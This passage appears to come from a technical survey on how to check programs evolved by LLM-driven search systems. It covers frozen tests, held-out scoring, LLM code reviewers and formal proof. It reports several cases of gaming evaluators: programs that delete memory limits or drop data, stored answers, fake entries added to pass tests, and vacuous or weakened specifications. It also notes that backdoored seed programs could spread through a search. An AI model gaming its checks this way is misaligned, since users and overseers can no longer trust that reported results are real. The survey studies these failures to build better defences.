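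The experiment does not show which of the variant's two changes caused the failure. Raw error messages may have revealed how to satisfy the tests, and the acceptance rule did not include security. A search that hid the messages and rejected changes that reduced security might have failed less badly.

### Frozen tests and repairs that cannot lower either score

SecGent, the system in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), uses a stricter acceptance rule. It repairs one program at a time instead of evolving a population. Before any code is written, an LLM uses the task and relevant entries from the CWE catalogue to write one functional test and one security test. Once a validator approves the tests, they stay fixed, so a faulty program cannot influence their expected results. The LLM that writes the code receives error messages when the code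 fails, but never the tests.

Each program y gets a functional score F(y) and a security score S(y), which are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. SecGent accepts a repaired program y′ only if

F(y′) ≥ F(y) and S(y′) ≥ S(y), with at least one score higher.

If a program works but is insecure, SecGent accepts a repair only if the new version passes both the functionality and security tests. An evaluator using a weighted sum with a large weight on security would also accept a secure version that no longer works.

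The rule that gives this protection would also prevent harness B in the earlier example from replacing A, because B's functional score is lower. A population search that started with a lopsided program might therefore never reach a more balanced one. Keeping the best program for each of several sets of weights avoids this but allows more trade-offs.

Al Mamun and Uddin tested SecGent on CWEval with five LLMs, which wrote 2,975 programs. SecGent tried to repair each program up to twice and accepted repairs to 291. The researchers judged the results with CWEval's own tests, which SecGent had not used during repair. Of the 291 programs, 71 newly passed both the functional and the security test, while 11 that had passed both before repair no longer did.

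Most of the benefit came from making broken programs work. Of the 71 programs that improved, 66 had originally failed the functional test. Repair raised the secure pass rate of the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 89.4% to 92.1%.

The 11 losses show the weakness of the method, which is that SecGent's validator checks that a test has the right form but not that its expected answers are correct. In one task, the program had to return the output of a command that lists a directory's contents. The generated test wrongly expected the directory's own name to appear in the list. The original program was correct but failed this test, so the LLM added a fake entry with the missing name. The repaired program passed SecGent's test but failed CWEval's.

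Freezing the tests had preserved the mistake, and the fake entry counted as an improvement under the acceptance rule. Such losses were rare with two repair attempts per program, but they would be more likely in a search that tried thousands of candidates.

### Programs evolved by systems like AlphaEvolve

A limited literature search found no study that measured how often programs evolved by AlphaEvolve or similar systems contain vulnerabilities, but several papers warn about the risk. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve could amplify vulnerabilities if successive generations reinforce malicious changes. *SeaEvo* (2026), which introduces another evolutionary system, cautions that evolved programs may be unsafe outside the benchmarks used to score them and recommends human review before production use.

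Vulnerabilities could also enter with the seed programs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that can start from a library of existing programs and distribute them across its islands. If the library comes from an untrusted source, a program in it may contain a backdoor, which the search could spread or refine. A backdoor that stays inactive during the tests would not lower the program's score. The paper recommends checking where seed programs come from, scanning them for vulnerabilities and running them in isolation.

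The risk depends on how people use the evolved program. Vulnerabilities hardly matter if the user keeps only the program's output, such as a packing of circles, but a program that handles requests from the public is much more exposed to attack.

Researchers could measure the effect of search by attacking the seed program, the winners of repeated searches that score only functionality, and the highest-scoring programs sampled independently for the same task with the same LLM and token budget. If the evolved winners were more vulnerable than the sampled ones, repeated rewriting would be a likely cause. If both groups were equally vulnerable, the more likely cause would be the LLM's code or the choice of programs by functional score alone.

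## Stronger tests, held-out scoring and code reviewers

The harness that scored 100% while writing insecure code passed every test the search used to select it. Checking whether a winning program works therefore takes other evidence, and the easiest source is test cases held out from the search.

### Held-out scoring

Held-out cases correct for luck and expose both overfitting and stored answers. If the held-out set is as large as the search set, scoring ten finalists adds only 1% to the work of evaluating 1,000 candidates. A bigger drawback is that these cases cannot guide the search. A small set also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A program that is right on 70% of inputs will usually score between 61% and 79% on 100 cases.

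Held-out cases can also help choose the final candidate. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) evolved faster ways of stating problems for a general-purpose solver. For each run, it compared the fastest candidate on the search cases with the best one on separate validation cases. Choosing by validation gave a larger speed-up on unseen cases for every search strategy, but the study covered only eight problems and one LLM.

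Once a held-out set has been used to choose the winner, it no longer gives a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy. Suppose every finalist is right on exactly 70% of inputs, and the finalists make their mistakes independently. In each round, the user scores ten new finalists on the same 100 held-out cases, keeps the highest-scoring program so far, adjusts the prompt and runs the search again.

| Round | Finalists scored so far | Typical best score on the held-out set | Expected score on fresh cases |
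|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 77% | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 50 | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 100 | 81% | 70% |

The user sees steady progress, but the programs have not improved. The held-out cases influenced the result through the user's choices, even though the LLM never had access to them.

The same thing happens if the search uses the set automatically. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) suggests a validation tool that would be used only to detect overfitted programs, so that the search does not refine them. This could remove many bad parents, but over many generations the surviving programs would be those that fit the validation cases. The user would then need a third set, used only once, for scoring at the end.

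The contents of the final set must also stay secret. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) evolved GPU programs with three frontier models and scored them on a held-out configuration only after the search. One kind of gaming it describes is a program that explicitly lists a held-out configuration whose details had been disclosed. A program can therefore be tailored to a test it has never run on.

Testing on fresh cases does not expose a flaw in the scoring rule, such as the missing check in the transaction-scheduling task. It also reveals little if the fresh cases are too similar to those used in the search. In *Let the Barbarians In*, searches that used more varied patterns of machine availability produced cloud-machine policies that handled unseen workloads better.

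The amount of feedback matters too. On the same task, reporting only the average cost led to savings of 7.7%, reporting the five worst cases led to 13.0%, and giving a detailed breakdown of every case led to 10.2%. The guide attributes the lower savings from the full breakdown to overfitting.

### Programs and tests that evolve together

A user without tests can ask an LLM to write them, but some of the expected answers will be wrong. *CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that starts from a written task description and evolves the programs and the tests in turn. It runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into a group. Each program in the group then scores

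√(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

Four programs that pass the same eight tests each score 16, while a lone program that passes nine tests scores 9. The rule is based on the assumption that programs that agree are more likely to be right, since there are many different ways to be wrong.

CoCoEvo scores each test on two measures. *Confidence* is high when high-scoring programs pass the test. *Discrimination* is highest when half the programs pass, because a test that every program passes cannot separate good programs from bad ones. The system keeps each test that no other test beats on both measures, then drops those with below-average confidence.

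The researchers tried the system on 80 programming contest problems, with an average of 644 hidden tests per problem. Each method could call the LLM 100 times to write or repair code and then submitted one program per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
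| Pick a program at random | 35% | 44% | 32% | 69% |
| Self-Repair: fix programs that fail generated tests | 33% | 42% | 29% | 61% |
| CodeT: group programs by agreement, without evolution | 46% | 48% | 41% | 73% |
| CoCoEvo | 50% | 56% | 45% | 76% |

Self-Repair did worse than a random pick because it changed programs to satisfy wrong tests. CoCoEvo solved three to seven more of the 80 problems than CodeT. With Qwen2.5-Coder, evolving the tests accounted for about three of the problems solved.

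When the system kept the hardest tests, meaning those that the most programs failed, the share of problems solved fell to 37%, below the 44% for a random pick. A test with a wrong expected answer fails nearly every correct program, so this rule filled the test set with incorrect tests.

Agreement can also favor incorrect programs. If nine programs share a mistake and pass the same six tests, each scores 18, while the one correct program may pass all ten tests and score only 10. This is a risk when one LLM writes all the programs and tests, because it may misread the task the same way each time.

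### Tests as uncertain evidence

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) addresses this risk by using the few examples in the problem statement as trusted tests, called anchors, and treating every other test only as evidence. It keeps a probability that each program is correct and a probability that each test is valid, and updates both as the programs run.

Let b be the probability that a test is valid. When a program passes the test, the system multiplies the odds that the program is correct by

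[b + α(1 − b)] / [βb + γ(1 − b)].

Here α is the chance that a correct program passes an invalid test, β the chance that a wrong program passes a valid one, and γ the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. BACE sets these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 for generated tests. Programs and generated tests both start with a probability of 0.2.

Suppose a new program passes a new generated test. The top of the fraction is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the bottom is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.24. The program's odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.29, so passing this untrusted test raises its probability of being correct from 20% to only 22.6%.

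An anchor is much stronger evidence because it is certainly valid. Passing one multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/0.2 = 5, which raises the probability from 20% to 56%. If the program fails, the probability drops to zero.

The system then uses the programs to judge the tests. If the program that passed the anchor also passes a generated test, the probability that the test is valid rises from 20% to 49%. If a program that failed the anchor passes the test, the test's probability falls to about 17%. (These figures leave out an optional factor that slows the updates.)

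When two programs pass and fail the same tests, BACE looks for an input on which their outputs differ. It adds two tests for that input, one expecting each output. At least one of these tests must be wrong, and later evidence should show which.

Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 recent contest problems. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 71.3%, compared with 67.5% for CodeSIM, the best earlier system they tried, and 50.0% for a single direct answer. With a small Qwen model, it solved 30.0%, compared with 25.0% for CodeSIM. These leads over CodeSIM amount to three and four problems, so chance could explain them. Removing the anchors had a clearer effect, reducing the number of the 37 hardest problems that GPT-5 mini solved from 19 to 14.

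The update rule treats each test as separate evidence, so passing 20 new generated tests would raise a program's estimated probability of being correct from 20% to about 85%, even if all 20 tests contained the same misunderstanding. BACE reduces this risk by keeping only one test from each group that the same set of programs passes. But more than a quarter of its final programs with GPT-5 mini were still wrong, and neither paper tested security.

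### Fuzzing and reference programs

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, endless loops or broken rules. It takes computing time but does not require working out correct answers in advance. Checking only for crashes would miss the faulty maximum function, because it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers instead of crashing. To catch it, the evaluator also needs a rule, such as that the result must be in the list and no number in the list may exceed it.

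The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. About one in 1,076 random lists of ten numbers from -100 to 100 exposes the fault. If the generator also varies the length from one to ten, about one list in ten exposes it, because short lists are often entirely negative.

When no simple rule defines a right answer, the evaluator can compare the candidate with a trusted reference program. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) shows that such references can be unreliable. The study began with 424 Python and Java programs from well-known benchmarks. All had been labelled correct and had passed an initial audit, but further checks found defects in 79 of them, though 29 of these failed only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer the language can store.

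In 82 cases, an LLM had rejected a reference program and proposed a fix that gave a different output on some generated input. That input was valid for the task in 64 cases. The fix's output matched the task description in 57 of these, and the reference's output matched it in only two. Because an LLM had already rejected these references, the ratio would be less lopsided for references in general. But an evaluator that always treated the reference as correct would have rejected the better program in those 57 cases.

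Farrag also found that the released code for one benchmark defined its tests but never ran them. All 533 reference programs passed, and so did 252 programs with known bugs. When the tests ran, 507 of the reference programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. Giving the evaluator a few programs it should reject can catch this kind of failure before a search.

Users must also decide whether to generate new inputs for every candidate. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends using fixed random seeds and then checking the winners on held-out data. Fixed seeds give every candidate the same inputs, which makes scores repeatable and comparisons fairer, but a faulty program that passes those inputs once will always pass them. An evaluator could use fixed inputs to measure speed and fresh ones to check correctness.

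### Limits on what the search may change

Some exploits become impossible if the LLM can edit only the part of the program that needs improving. *Let the Barbarians In* links whole-file rewrites to more frequent and subtler exploits than those from edits within a marked area. The guide gives examples rather than rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In one task, programs had to place AI models on GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. An LLM that could rewrite the whole file deleted the variable containing the memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In the Cloudcast task, the LLM was meant to improve only the function that finds routes for data. A full rewrite left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

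Narrow edits make it harder for the search to find a completely different design. The guide still recommends starting with them. It recommends allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, and after removing any code that does not need to evolve. The system also has to enforce the boundary, which OpenEvolve did not do in the cache experiments.

An exploit may also be in the code that the LLM is allowed to edit. One task was to spread an AI model's parts, called experts, across GPUs. One program balanced the load by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. Assigning the experts was the program's job, so limiting edits would not have prevented this. The researchers instead required at least one copy of each expert.

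Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to check that code outside the editable blocks has not changed. It also recommends several inexpensive checks on each candidate:

- Reject code that uses certain risky functions. The list includes "eval", so this rule would catch the insecure number-list program from the first section. It would also reject legitimate uses of the same functions.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs. This catches programs that depend on chance, but a program that is consistently wrong will pass.
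- Look at the running time. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer, although a slower one may have done so too.

The guidance includes no measurements of how many exploits these checks catch. It also recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the LLM cannot see. More generally, the candidate program must not have access to the scoring code, because no other check is reliable if the candidate can alter the result.

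### Language models as scorers and as filters

Some requirements are hard to turn into a test. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. A program can do this trivially by listing both sets and pairing their objects in order, which earns a perfect score for matching but gives a mathematician no insight.

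The researchers therefore had an LLM look for cheating, check whether the code did what its description claimed, and rate its simplicity. They combined these ratings with the measured score. But when the same model rated the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the entire range.

No weighting solves this problem. Suppose a cheating program has a measured score of 1.0 and an honest one has 0.8. If the LLM's rating counts for 5% of the total, the cheating program wins by 0.95 to 0.81 even when the LLM rates it 0 and the honest program 1. If the rating counts for 30%, the honest program wins. But a poor program with a measured score of 0.6 and a lucky rating of 1 now gets 0.72, while the honest program with an unlucky rating of 0 gets 0.56, so a search that keeps the highest scores will favor programs that were rated too high by chance.

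Brown and colleagues conclude that LLMs are better used as filters that reject cheating programs. Their LLM check, together with explicit instructions in the prompt, stopped the trick of listing both sets. But it missed a program on another problem that got a nearly perfect score by searching for a suitable partner for each object, which again gave no mathematical insight.

Review was affordable in this study, where a run of 200 iterations cost about $10 and each review used roughly half as many tokens as writing the program. But a filter has many chances to fail during a search. If it has a 1% chance of missing each exploit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%. Vesper's reviewing agent would have faced this problem too.

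### How well models find errors

*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) found that older open models were poor reviewers. Four models judged 356 short C programs, 201 of which passed all their tests. Gemma 7B approved almost everything, and Llama 3 8B rejected almost everything. Llama 3 70B was right about 65% of the time, only slightly better than the 56% it would have scored by approving every program.

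The models did no better on security. Llama 3 70B detected five of the 25 weaknesses that a static analyser had found. Gemma detected 23 but also flagged most of the safe programs. Accuracy alone is a misleading way to judge a reviewer when weaknesses are rare. Llama 3 8B found only one of the 25, yet its accuracy was 97–99% because it nearly always answered "no".

The same models were more useful when they had evidence from running the code. Llama 3 70B repaired 59% of the incorrect programs when it was given the tests that each program had failed.

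Newer models are far better at judging short programs. Farrag tested six in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, after corrections to the benchmark's labels. When also asked to explain the problem and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%.

In the earlier example, 73 of the 123 programs that passed the tests were wrong. At the verdict-only rates, the reviewer would keep about 48 of the correct programs and, on average, fewer than one of the wrong ones, reducing the share of wrong programs from 59% to about 1.5%.

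That is probably too optimistic, because programs that have passed a search's tests tend to have subtler faults than the bugs in a benchmark. If the reviewer missed 20% of these faults, about 23% of the programs would be wrong, which would still be a considerable improvement.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of correct and buggy modules to review in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. On 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real errors made by LLMs, but only 9 of 504 errors a tool created by changing a single operation. Tests with artificial bugs can therefore make a reviewer look safer than it is.

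On the full set of 114 pairs, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. The rate at which they rejected correct modules varied much more, from 2% to 59%. A software team would soon ignore a reviewer that raised so many false alarms. A search can tolerate more false alarms because it can generate another candidate, but a reviewer that always rejects a sound design will steer the search away from it.

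When Mahmud asked three weaker models to give their reasons before the verdict, accuracy rose by eight percentage points on average. Asking them to trace the logic after the verdict did not help. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation.

Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same model did not help either, because all five verdicts were the same on 93–94% of modules. An exploit that gets past such a reviewer once will probably get past it again.

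A different model may notice different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 items (documents, scripts and code modules), only ten of which were code. Two reviews by the model that had written the items found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the second model's ability rather than from combining different models.

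These detection rates are much lower than Farrag's, but the task was harder because Song counted every error, whereas a filter can reject a program after finding one. If a reviewer has an independent 43% chance of finding each of five errors, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. A winning program with a single subtle flaw is more dangerous, and this reviewer would miss the flaw more than half the time.

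In Kadam's experiments, using the same number of calls to generate more programs and choosing among them with a static analyser usually worked at least as well as using a reviewing agent. The experiments measured code quality and security, not evaluator exploits. Generating more candidates would make the problem of exploits worse unless something filtered them.

A reviewer's fix also should not automatically replace the original program. When Farrag's models wrongly rejected correct programs, 35 of their 121 proposed fixes broke the program or failed to run. A search can avoid losing correct programs by keeping the original and adding the fix as a new candidate. Neither Farrag nor Mahmud tested whether newer models can find security weaknesses, so their results do not show that Dolcetti and colleagues' finding on vulnerabilities is out of date.

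### People reviewing the winner

An expert can usually read a single candidate program, though nobody can read thousands. In *Let the Barbarians In*, the evolved programs averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve, 406 with GEPA and 458 with ShinkaEvolve, and the researchers say they readily understood the solutions in all ten case studies. Limiting program length makes programs easier to read and discourages code that stores answers to particular tests.

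Waiting until the end of a search to inspect the programs can be expensive, because an exploit may have taken over the population by then and the search may have to be repeated. Most of the guide's searches cost at most $30 and took a few hours, so repeating one is cheap. But each search in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* took about four days on 16 GPUs and used about $2,500 worth of LLM calls. Brown and colleagues recommend that an expert look at the leading programs periodically during the search.

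The reviewer should run the program on a small example instead of relying on its comments. When Brown and colleagues asked for new mathematical objects that a given formula would count, the programs often came with long, promising descriptions. Many turned out to be meaningless when the researchers tried to construct an example.

None of these studies measured how often people catch a flawed program that scored highest. METR's maintainers gave inconsistent verdicts, which suggests that one expert's approval is not conclusive.

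Going down the list of finalists until one looks acceptable also weakens the review. If a reviewer misses one bad program in ten and every finalist is bad, the reviewer has a 65% chance of approving at least one of the first ten. After a few rejections for the same reason, repairing the evaluator and running the search again is safer.

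## Formal proof as the evaluator

A formal proof can show that a program meets a requirement on every input, whereas most of the checks described so far run the program on only some inputs or depend on a reader's judgement. A *formal specification* states the requirement in a precise logical language, and a person or an LLM writes a proof that the program meets it. A *proof checker* then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

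A specification usually has a precondition P, which says what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which says what the output must be like. For a program C, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, the proof must establish that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

The repaired function from the first section finds the largest number in a list by starting with the first one. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that "best" is one of the numbers read so far and none of them exceeds it. This is true at the start, when the program has read only the first number. It stays true after each new number because the program replaces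 "best" exactly when the new number is larger. At the end the program has read the whole list, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

This argument covers lists of any length. The faulty version starts with 0, which may not be in the list, so the invariant can fail before the loop begins. No other proof can work, because the claim is false for [-5, -2, -8].

With random tests, a large enough search will find a faulty program that passes by luck. Formal proof avoids this risk however many candidates the search tries, because a program that breaks its specification on even one allowed input has no valid proof.

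Users have to trust the proof checker, but not the LLM that wrote the proof. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, a small core called the kernel checks every step. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which saves work but requires users to trust more software.

An LLM may also try to avoid proving its code correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) screened for programs that assumed something false, from which any conclusion follows, or that used Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a missing proof. It also stopped models from replacing the postcondition with "true". An evaluator that relies on proofs therefore needs to reject unproved assumptions and prevent the LLM from changing the specification.

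### What counts as sorted

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but the only postcondition they write is "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The table shows what happens as the user adds requirements.

| Postcondition | A wrong program that still satisfies it |
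|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| It also contains the same values as the input | Turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2] |
| It also contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

The last version requires the output to contain exactly the input's items in sorted order, so only the sorted list satisfies it. The transaction scheduler that left out 297 of 300 transactions passed its evaluator because of a similar gap. The evaluator checked only that the output was a rearrangement of the transactions it contained, and a proof of that condition would have certified the scheduler.

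Even the full sorting specification does not limit the running time or require the program to leave the original list unchanged. If the program sorts orders by price, the specification also leaves open whether orders with equal prices should stay in date order. A proof shows that the program meets its specification on every input, not only the tested ones, but the specification can still differ from what the user needs.

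A precondition can also be wrong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array, counting from zero. The right precondition is that k is less than the array's size. If an LLM writes "less than the size minus one", the proof no longer covers removing the last element, and the program may do anything in that case.

### Results on benchmarks

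LLMs have become much better at writing verified code. Verina contains 189 short tasks in Lean, and CLEVER contains 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) re-examined CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. *P³* (2026) plans a program and its proof together. *VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming competitions. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran their system, VCG, on 687 of these problems in *Verified but Vacuous*.

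| Benchmark | What the AI had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 2025 | Proof | 4.9% (o3, one attempt) |
| Verina, March 2026 | Proof | 68.8% (Goedel-Code-Prover) |
| Verina, August 2026 | Program and proof | 72.0% (Gemini 3 Pro with P³) |
| Vericoding benchmark, 2025 | Program and proof | 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus, 82% in Dafny |
| CLEVER, 2025 | Specification, program and proofs | 1 of 161 |
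| CLEVER, May 2026 | Specification, program and proofs | Up to 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest, 2026 | Specification, program and proof | 5.5% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (VCG) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because later systems often had more attempts and better tools. In the vericoding rates, a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model reached 18% in Lean, 31% in Verus and 68% in Dafny.

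Errors in the CLEVER benchmark partly explain its low scores. CLEVER requires a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a human-written reference, but Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong references in 80 of the 161 entries. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. A correct specification is not equivalent to a wrong one, so the benchmark rejected correct specifications. On entries without such errors, the best agent completed the whole task up to 96.2% of the time.

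Specifications that are too weak have the opposite effect. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poorly translated from another language. The models were not at fault in these cases, since they had proved exactly the specifications they were given.

The problem can be much worse when an LLM writes the specification. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs using an existing method based on Dafny. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had proved, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that their answers were right. The example in the prompt also lacked a postcondition, and it put the expected answers in statements that Dafny assumes to be true during verification.

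The paper's headline figure is even lower. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined condition. But that measure also excludes meaningful postconditions written directly into the program, so the 94.7% figure is better evidence of missing guarantees.

VCG requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate how this can happen. Their example specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only a result of at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it.

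Other weak specifications are harder to spot. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task requires pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. A model's specification required only that the numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.7-Code had the same verification rate with its own specifications as with reference ones, although its own covered substantially fewer of the requirements, a difference that the verification rate alone would not have revealed.

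### Proof as a fitness score

A proof checker returns only pass or fail, which gives an evolutionary search as little direction as an all-or-nothing test score. Bérczi (2026) reports in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* that AlphaEvolve searches without a graded score tend to stall or exploit loopholes.

AutoICE, by Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), uses a verifier's result as the fitness score. An LLM writes C programs with specifications, then combines and mutates them. A candidate gets one point if it passes the basic checks of Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, and a second if Frama-C proves all the goals that follow from the specification. The search stops at the first candidate with two points. AutoICE verified 90.4% of its tasks, compared with 85.4% for the best earlier approach. When the task descriptions covered only what the code should do,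 it verified 88.3%, compared with 65%.

This scoring gives little partial credit. A program with 12 of its 13 goals proved scores one point, the same as a program with none proved. The LLM also receives the verifier's messages, which may help it repair the program but do not affect which candidate the search selects.

Scoring the share of proved goals would give more guidance, but it could reward weaker specifications. If the LLM deletes the requirement behind the unproved goal, the score rises from 12 out of 13 to 12 out of 12. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger verified projects, counts only complete solutions, partly because easy specifications can inflate partial scores. AutoICE's two-point score has the same weakness because it doesn't measure how much the specification requires. A user could avoid this by writing one list of requirements and scoring every candidate against it.

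Partial credit can also come from the structure of the proof. Goedel-Code-Prover splits a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and counts the logical and program operations in each. In one example, a theorem with 18 operations splits into lemmas with seven and eight. The score depends mainly on the harder lemma, so it is about 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. It drops to zero if the lemmas do not imply the theorem or if random testing finds a case where one is false. The system uses this score to search for proofs of a fixed program, but an evolutionary search could use a similar score to compare programs.

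Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) evolved spacecraft controllers in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*. Each candidate included the numbers for a *certificate*, a mathematical function that shows the controller does its job safely. Candidates with a valid certificate ranked first, ordered by what the certificate guaranteed, such as the time needed to dock. Those without one stayed in the population only if there were places left. Checking a certificate used exact fractions and took milliseconds, and Lean then checked a full proof for the best designs.

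The researchers also tested whether certificates need to guide the search or can wait until the end. In one experiment, they ranked docking controllers by their simulated performance and reserved half the places in the population for certified designs. The search produced 515 certified designs out of 10,120. Without the reserved places it produced none, and looking for new certificates afterwards succeeded for only two designs.

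Some of the uncertified controllers may have been safe, because failing to find a certificate does not prove that a controller is dangerous. The search also adjusted only numbers in a fixed formula, not code. Still, the result suggests that a search guided only by performance can move away from provably safe designs, and requiring a proof at the end may leave the user with no design that passes.

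### Proving a result without proving the program

In mathematics, the user may need to prove only what the program found. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the finite-field Kakeya problem. The goal is to find the smallest set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, on a grid with p points along each dimension, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges.

AlphaEvolve searched for a program that builds such sets for any p, and the evaluator scored it on many primes. One of its three-dimensional constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set has at most

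p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which for p = 5 is 53 of the grid's 125. The two largest terms match the best earlier result, so the improvement is small.

The evaluator had tried only some primes, so the researchers gave promising constructions to Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, which derived proofs and formulas for their sizes. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the written proof into a complete Lean proof.

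This last step worked only because the proof was fairly elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

The Lean proof concerns the set of points, not AlphaEvolve's program. If the program crashed for some large prime, the theorem would still be true. A verifier that accepts bad candidates earlier in the process may waste time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass Lean's kernel. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches what they meant to prove.

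Some software can provide a proof with each result. A SAT solver decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It can support a yes with the values themselves, which are easy to check, and a no with a proof that a separate program checks. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), the evaluator for evolved SAT solvers checked both kinds of answer. Users could keep running these checks after the search, which would catch any wrong answer from a faulty solver, though the solver might still fail to answer.

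This does not work for every program. A web server may return the right page and also send a password to an attacker, so proving only that it returns the right page is not enough.

### Which security properties a proof can cover

Proof is attractive for security because it covers the rare inputs that an attacker looks for. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that testing with AI attackers cannot give the same assurance, because it may miss an attack. Another attacker with a better model or more time may find it.

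*Memory safety* is one of the easier properties to specify. It requires, among other things, that every array access stay within the array's bounds. This rule is the same for every program, so a verifier can apply it without a description of the program's purpose. The vericoding benchmark includes 172 tasks from a collection that focuses on memory safety and functional correctness, and at least one model solved 78% of them in Verus.

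A proof that a function never reads outside an array may depend on the precondition that its caller supplies a valid position. If an unverified web page passes on whatever number a visitor types, the proof no longer rules out an out-of-bounds read. The verified part of the program has to check the visitor's input itself.

*Information flow* concerns whether secrets affect what an outsider can see. If x is the public input and s and s′ are any two possible secrets, the requirement is that

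C(x, s) = C(x, s′),

where C gives the output visible to the outsider. This compares two runs, while an ordinary postcondition describes only one, so a verifier may have to reason about two copies of the program at once. The rule is often too strict as written. A password check has to reveal whether a guess was right, for example, so the specification must say what the program is allowed to reveal.

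The proof usually leaves out running time. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. It returns "no" to every wrong guess, but takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An attacker who can measure this precisely can work out the password one letter at a time, with at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. A specification can require that the program's steps and memory accesses do not depend on the secret, but the processor may still leak information in ways that the proof's model of it omits.

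A proven program can also fail because of the system around it. An archive importer may provably reject every file name that points outside its folder, but still write outside the folder if it contains a link to another location. To rule this out, the proof needs a model of the file system. The compiler, the libraries and the server's settings raise similar problems. A person must also decide who should have access to which records, although once that policy is written, a proof can show that a program follows it.

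### The cost of proofs and specifications

Proofs can be far longer than the programs they cover. Verina's reference programs have a median length of nine lines, while Goedel-Code-Prover's successful proofs on Verina and two similar benchmarks averaged between 130 and 167 lines. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) notes that getting a verifier to accept an argument can take substantial work even when people understand it. During a search, every change to the program may require a new proof.

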